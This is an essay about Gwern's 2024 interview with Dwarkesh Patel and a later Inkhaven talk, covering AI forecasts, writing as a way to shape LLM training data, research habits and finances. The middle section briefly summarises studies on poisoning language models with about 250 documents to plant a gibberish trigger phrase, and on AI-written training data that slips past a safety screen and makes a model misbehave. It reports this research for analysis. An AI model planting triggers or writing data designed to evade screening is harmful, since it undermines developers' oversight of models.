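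Some commenters on Hacker News objected that Gwern ignored how companies and customers behave. Gwern did touch on this briefly, predicting that automation would start at the bottom because people would find that more palatable. But Gwern didn't mention customers who want to deal with a person, or managers who protect their departments. They also assumed that the person at the top would have good taste, although companies promote people for other reasons too. The evidence from Anthropic and DeepMind can't be used to settle the objection, because AI companies are unusually keen to use their own products. People also run both companies, so neither shows whether a human-led firm would beat one made up entirely of AIs.

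### Three tests for a project

Gwern had three tests for deciding what to work on before AGI arrived, and tried to avoid any project that failed all of them:

- They would enjoy it whatever AI could do.
- It was only the human part of a job, such as a proposal that an AI could carry out later.
- It recorded something that nobody had written down, such as a preference or a judgment.

Gwern explained that "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". An AI may predict which flavour a person will choose, but the choice is valuable because it is that person's own. By these tests, Gwern thought many people were working on projects with almost no lasting value, because they did not enjoy the work and it recorded nothing an AI couldn't work out or produce within a few years.

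Any hobby passes the first test. The second depends on the forecast, because a proposal is useful only if somebody or something eventually carries it out. The third is the most distinctive, and Gwern explained it further when Patel asked what future historians would be unable to recover. Gwern expected that a person's stable characteristics could be recovered from almost any body of writing, but that things the person might forget would be lost, such as how they felt on a particular day or what they thought of a film. By that reasoning, an ordinary diary may be worth more to a future historian than a careful statement of principles.

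### Writing as a vote

Gwern had also written that there had never been a more important time to write, because developers train LLMs on what people publish. Gwern told Patel that writing was a way of "voting on the future of the Shoggoth". The Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is a popular nickname for an LLM. Gwern thought writers could shape what future models value and how those models would treat them personally.

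Gwern's example was Kevin Roose, a journalist whose strange conversation with Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, became famous in 2023. Gwern said that later models from several companies treated Roose badly because they had learned about the episode. This is poor evidence that a single writer can influence models, because many people wrote about the conversation. Gwern gave a better example near the end of the interview, saying that a character called "Gwern" sometimes appeared in the output of models such as Claude 3, as a mentor or old wizard who urged people to write. A writer with a large and distinctive body of work can evidently leave a recognisable trace in models.

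Someone who publishes a million words supplies one ten-millionth of a training set of ten trillion words, and Patel raised the possibility that Gwern's own writing was only a tiny part of the data. Gwern replied that if people's values "aren't reflected online, then to the AI they don't exist". On this view, a writer's share of the data matters less than whether anyone else has expressed the same thing. Another article about a popular film will hardly change a model, but the only detailed account of a small community may supply most of the model's information about it.

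Later experiments partly support this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The phrase was deliberately unusual, so no other training text counteracted the 250 documents. Changing a model's view of honesty would presumably take many more documents.

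*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing values. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI behaves. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect without removing it. Fiction can also affect how models behave. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) had Claude write training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small model misbehave, and most of the successful data was fiction and role-play.

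In all of these experiments, the researchers chose how much of each kind of text the model saw. An ordinary writer cannot do that, and a developer may filter out their work or later train the model towards different values. Gwern's claim that unwritten values do not exist for an AI is too strong by Gwern's own account, since a model that can recover a person's stable characteristics from their writing could infer some values that the person never stated. Writing a value down still makes the model less likely to infer it wrongly, which matters most for people whose views differ from those of the most prolific writers.

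## How Gwern reads, writes and pays for it

Gwern recognised what GPT-3 meant partly because they had spent years reading AI papers with no particular project in mind. In 2024 they told Patel that they still spent most of their working day on such reading. In the morning they checked the previous day's changes to gwern.net, fixing spelling and formatting and making sure each addition was in the right place. Then they read Twitter and a feed of new posts and papers, often until a comment or question prompted them to write a reply. After lunch they did more of the same. They didn't start on whatever they were supposed to be working on until towards evening, when they were often exhausted. They ended the day at the gym. Gwern thinks people burn out when their work stops feeling rewarding, and then need to do something as different from it as possible. Lifting weights was the least computer-like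 activity Gwern could find.

This order leaves the worst part of the day for the planned project, which is odd for a writer but makes more sense if, as Gwern believes, the important writing can't be planned. They regard the daily corrections as mostly aesthetic, a way to pass the time between "sudden eruptions". They compared the work to gardening, with a long period of tending before each harvest.

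A year later, in *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, Gwern told Adam Mastroianni that they spent 99% of their time reading and 1% writing, with perhaps ten hours of reading and half an hour of writing on an average day. Those hours would make writing about 5% of the total. Gwern toned the numbers down in a note added afterwards. They had read for eight to ten hours a day between 2010 and 2020, when they did most of their writing to date. By late 2025, they spent a good part of each day on programming, language models, online chat, travel and meeting people. The routine Gwern described to Patel was probably a lighter version of the one that had led to the scaling essay.

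### Rabbit holes and small notes

When Patel asked what Gwern was trying to maximise in life, they answered "rabbit holes", meaning questions to pursue obsessively until there are no more answers to find. One began when they spent $10 on catnip and found their cat was immune to it. They wanted to know why some cats are immune, whether this varies between countries, which other plants or drugs might work, and how to predict which one a given cat would like.

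Gwern thinks a person can pursue only two or three rabbit holes at once, because an obsession crowds out other interests. Gwern usually stops when the next answer would require data that don't exist. For example, when they looked for a chemical relative of nicotine that might be better, they soon found that there was none, and they couldn't get the one related substance that interested them.

Gwern's longest failed research effort was on *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a Japanese animated series. They tried to read everything ever written about it in English to learn why it turned out the way it did, but burned out before finding an answer. Many years later they came to understand it by chance, but no longer cared enough to write it up.

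Most of what Gwern reads leads to no essay, or only to a short note such as "Hmm, that's funny" or "Huh, another example of that". Gwern told Patel that anyone who watched these notes pile up would find each step reasonable but not brilliant. Readers see only the result after ten years, which looks like magic. Gwern borrowed the comparison from the magician Teller, who made cockroaches appear from a top hat by going to more trouble over the insects than any spectator would think reasonable.

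Gwern also said that they seem smarter in conversation than they are, because they are often repeating something they have already written or thought through. At Inkhaven they gave more credit to memory. They have always had a good visual memory for language, and said that people who read just as widely but forget the odd details get much less out of it. This makes the method harder to copy than the 2024 interview suggests, because someone with an ordinary memory could take the same notes and never connect them.

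### Two kinds of essay

Gwern expands some of his essays by adding examples of a pattern. Patel asked about one of his favourites, *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, in which Gwern argues that many systems learn at two levels. A fast inner learner makes everyday decisions but may be pursuing the wrong goal. A slow, wasteful outer learner keeps it in check by responding to what really matters, such as death or bankruptcy.

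A company shows why both levels are necessary. If its managers' only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, they would get a single yes or no after millions of decisions and couldn't tell which one was responsible. They need faster ways to plan. But planners can fool themselves, so bankruptcy is still needed to eventually remove companies whose plans don't work.

The first versions of the essay were about why corporations don't evolve. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Corporations differ from one another and some of them fail, but a successful one can't copy itself, and a division it spins off may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. (The copied teams of AIs that Gwern described elsewhere in the interview would remove this obstacle.) Gwern then read DeepMind's research on systems that learn how to learn, and added neural networks. He got a further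 example, pain, from philosophy papers. People can't decide to ignore pain, so it acts as a check on their cleverer judgements. By then the essay had roughly its present structure.

Gwern told Patel that they write other essays all at once, after suddenly seeing a connection between several unrelated things that may have bothered them for a long time. Their example was *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, one of their oldest essays. They had been reading about video games and other online media, as well as David Foster Wallace's writing on professional tennis, when it struck them that people were finding communities online while becoming isolated from the larger society.

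The essay is more favourable to these communities than its title suggests. Almost everyone will feel like a failure if they compare themselves with seven billion people by a single standard, such as money. A programmer who cares only what users of one programming language think has at most a few thousand rivals and can earn a recognisable place among them. But neighbours lose their common ground, so an American anime fan may have more in common with a Japanese one than with an American evangelical Christian. Gwern has since added links, quotations and examples but has hardly changed the argument.

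The essay quotes Wallace on the tennis player Michael Joyce, whom Wallace considered complete "though in a grotesquely limited way". Patel recalled Joyce as functionally illiterate, but the quoted passage describes basketball players, not Joyce, as unable to read. He asked what Gwern had given up in the same way. Gwern said they had given up travel, a social life and whatever career they might have had to read papers every day "until my eyes bleed". They also said they envied insiders at companies such as Anthropic.

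Gwern has to gather material over a long time for both kinds of essay, but finds the thesis at different stages. They worked out the thesis of *Backstop* by writing and revising it, and had the thesis of *Melancholy* before they began writing.

The scaling essay falls between the two. Gwern told Patel that they had come to believe in scaling without any eureka moment, but said at Inkhaven that the thesis had not "snapped into place" until the GPT-3 paper came out. The accounts are compatible if the belief grew gradually and the essay came suddenly. Gwern also dated the start of the process to about 2011 at Inkhaven, but to the mid-2000s when talking to Patel.

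At Inkhaven, Gwern described a related choice between starting from a general principle and starting from examples. "Commoditize Your Complement" starts from the software writer Joel Spolsky's principle that companies try to make the products people use alongside theirs free or very cheap, then adds cases until the pattern is obvious to the reader. This is a good way to explain a principle but a poor way to test one, because the author chooses the cases. The same worry applies to *Backstop*, since Gwern found more instances after starting to look for them.

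Gwern sometimes rejects a pattern. For years they collected examples of what they called "unsorting", which seemed to be a general idea in statistics, but they eventually decided that the examples resembled each other only by coincidence. They wrote an essay to say so, though they expected readers to find it rather pointless.

### Learning to finish

Gwern learned to turn their reading into articles by editing Wikipedia. They began in late middle school or early high school, skipping lunch to use the library's computers, and later spent between twenty minutes and eight hours a day on it. They told Patel that they had learned everything they know about writing there, and far more in general than at school or college. Wikipedia usually had no good article on their current obsession, which gave them a reason to do more than read. They began putting scattered facts together, first as small additions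 and then as full articles. Once they could finish an article, they could try other kinds of writing.

Gwern left Wikipedia partly because it had shifted towards deleting material. They consider the defining moment in that shift to be 2005, when a false biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler embarrassed the site. They said at Inkhaven that they had also wanted to publish original analysis and experiments on themself, which Wikipedia forbids. Their first big success afterwards was a detailed account of ordering from Silk Road, an online drug market that journalists had described only briefly.

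Patel suggested that Wikipedia could train a thousand more Gwerns. Gwern doubted that it still could, because its editors had become much more hostile to long, obsessive contributions. Gwern also did not know how anyone would build a replacement.

The experiments served as another apprenticeship. Gwern said they had few ideas when they started their site in 2010, so they measured things such as caffeine's effect on their sleep. Each experiment gave them something to write about and a reason to learn a new statistical method. Gwern saw many other people start similar projects and abandon them. Five or six told Gwern they had begun blinded trials of very small doses of LSD, hoping to prove Gwern wrong, but never reported a result. Gwern attributes this to flakiness, though people whose results matched Gwern's would also have had little wish to announce them.

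Gwern explained why finishing matters so much using a model that the physicist William Shockley published in 1957. A scientist needs an idea, an experiment, an analysis, a write-up, a submission and a journal's acceptance, and failure at any stage means no publication. The chance of publishing is therefore the product of the chances of success at each stage. Gwern said a scientist who gets through each stage 60% of the time would publish ten papers for every one by a scientist who does so 50% of the time.

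The difference is smaller than that. Over six stages, the first scientist succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.5^6) and the second 4.7% of the time (0.6^6), or three times as often. A tenfold difference would take about thirteen stages. Still, a threefold difference is large for two people who would seem almost equally reliable at any single task.

Gwern also told the Inkhaven audience that they often don't know whether an essay is done until they notice, ten years later, that they have stopped changing it. They put drafts on their site and treat publication as one more edit. When an audience member suggested that Gwern cared more about sharing than about finishing, Gwern agreed that they were in favour of sharing. On this view, the people Gwern criticises have failed to make their work public, and doing that is a much lower standard than perfecting it.

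Language models have made part of the writing easier. Gwern built one of their 2025 poems on the one striking image in a bad poem by Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Gwern has also made a tool that puts messy notes into a logical order, according to their footnote in a forum copy of *Gwern's 2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*. They think that having a good idea is increasingly the hard part of writing.

### Arguing and rereading

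Gwern named arguing with people online as their most unusual successful habit. Patel laughed, but Gwern was serious. Many people have good ideas and never write them up, because the writing is tedious. Anger, which is easy to find online, gets Gwern through the tedium. The clearest example is the scaling essay, which Gwern wrote after seeing people on Twitter dismiss GPT-3.

At Inkhaven, Gwern made argument sound less central to their writing. They said they write almost entirely for themself and that the scaling essay was an exception, aimed at people concerned with AI safety. They choose whichever idea is annoying them most, and often hear its key paragraphs repeating in their head for days until they write them down. Irritation still motivates them, but it can come from an unfinished thought as easily as from an opponent. They also gave the audience a rule of writing something down after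 explaining it three times.

Gwern's other habit, working on the design of their website, looks more like procrastination. Patel mentioned the common complaint that they spend too much time on it, and Gwern admitted that they couldn't justify it by its benefit to society. They like having a beautiful site, and its looks help them bear to read an essay for the hundredth time. Checking a formatting change also takes them back to old pages at irregular intervals, where they notice mistakes or new connections. In a note added to the gwern.net transcript, Gwern advises beginners not to bother with web design until they have at least 100,000 words to publish.

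Gwern named two dangers of working alone. A writer with no colleagues can become arbitrarily wrong, especially about a grand theory. Independent writers can also explain something, see people online keep getting it wrong, and become so bitter that they turn into cranks. Gwern thought that spite helps a writer get an essay written, but that the writer must then drop it and move on to another subject.

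Arguing online partly protects Gwern from the first danger, because strangers are quick to point out errors. At Inkhaven, Gwern compared Hacker News comments to bug reports, which they use to improve the next version. But these critics arrive after publication, and a colleague checking the draft might have caught slips like the confusion over logarithms in the scaling essay. Argument can also make the second danger worse, since the anger that drives the writing is what Gwern says a writer must learn to let go.

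### The $12,000 figure

Gwern told Patel that Patreon, through which readers make regular payments, brought in about $900 to $1,000 a month. Savings covered the rest. Gwern had been lucky with some early Bitcoin and had made enough to write for a long time, but not forever. Patel's title describes Gwern as someone who predicted the course of AI on a "$12K/year salary", but Gwern had no salary and never gave a yearly budget.

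Patel multiplied the monthly donations by twelve and concluded that Gwern was living on less than $12,000 a year. This doesn't follow, because it leaves out Gwern's savings. The donations came to between $10,800 and $12,000 a year, and any spending from savings would be on top of that. Gwern did not correct him, perhaps because the amount from savings was small, but neither of them said how much it was.

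Gwern said they lived like a graduate student "but with better ramen". To keep costs down, they lived somewhere remote, cooked their own food, used a free gym, rarely travelled and had no health insurance. When their bedroom floor began to collapse because damp had rotted the wood under it, they helped prop it up with a joist and scrap wood, and accepted that some insects might get in.

Patel was still surprised that this amount could cover rent, a cat and emergencies, and some listeners also doubted it. Gwern replied that they were in excellent health and had not had a real emergency, and that this could not last. That partly answers the doubt, since someone with few expenses and no emergencies could plausibly live in a cheap area on roughly this amount, though Gwern did not say what they paid for housing. But going without insurance only delays medical costs until somebody becomes ill.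 Gwern could also draw on savings if something went wrong, unlike a person who earns $12,000 and has nothing else. The doubters have a good case against the figure in the title, but a weaker one against Gwern's account of how they lived.

Gwern said they had been lucky with Bitcoin, with their health and with being content to live like a monk, so other writers could not imitate them. Those writers might instead earn money from a newsletter, or write in their spare time while working as programmers.

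### What the donations changed

Money was also the main thing keeping Gwern from moving to San Francisco. They called themself a miser and hated to think how many months of writing they would give up for each month there. They said they would accept at once if somebody offered them $50,000 to $100,000 a year to move and continue writing full time. Patel thought that sounded very doable. He writes in his episode notes that he persuaded Gwern to create a donation page after the interview. Gwern already has one in the transcript, so they probably updated that answer during editing.

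Branwen reports that the appeal brought in six-figure donations over the following years and many offers of short-term housing. Branwen brought forward their move and began spending much more time in the Bay Area in May 2025. Six figures means at least $100,000, and Branwen was writing no later than 2026, so the donations averaged roughly $50,000 a year or more. $50,000 is about the bottom of the range they had named.

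More company should reduce the risk that Gwern is wrong and nobody points it out, but it also takes time from the reading their method depends on. In 2024 Gwern warned that writers who travel and attend events neglect their work and harm their later writing in ways they can't yet see. By late 2025 Gwern was trying to work out how to avoid doing the same. The donations were not the only reason Gwern was reading less, since Gwern says their reading had already declined after 2020.

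Patel hoped that proper funding for Gwern would show people they could make a living from independent research. If it did, he argued, "More Gwerns would exist." Gwern replied that they didn't necessarily want more Gwerns, only more people writing and acting on their own initiative. Gwern would be happy if someone wrote better Reddit comments without earning any money, or hosted copies of documents to keep links working without writing anything.

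The donations only partly support Patel's view. They show that readers will pay for independent research once its author is well known and has appeared on a popular podcast. But Gwern had practiced for years on Wikipedia without pay, and had published the scaling essay four years before the appeal. Money that arrives this late can keep a researcher going, but it does little for someone still learning to finish an article, unless the hope of getting it persuades them to continue.

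Inkhaven, where Gwern worked as a writing coach, comes closer to what Gwern wanted. The organisers required every participant to publish at least 500 words a day or leave, so people practise finishing pieces before anyone has heard of them. Participants voted Gwern the top coach in both surveys, though some found Gwern's feedback very tough and sometimes unhelpful. Coaching took more of Gwern's writing time than expected, and Gwern planned to do less of it at the next residency, in April 2026.
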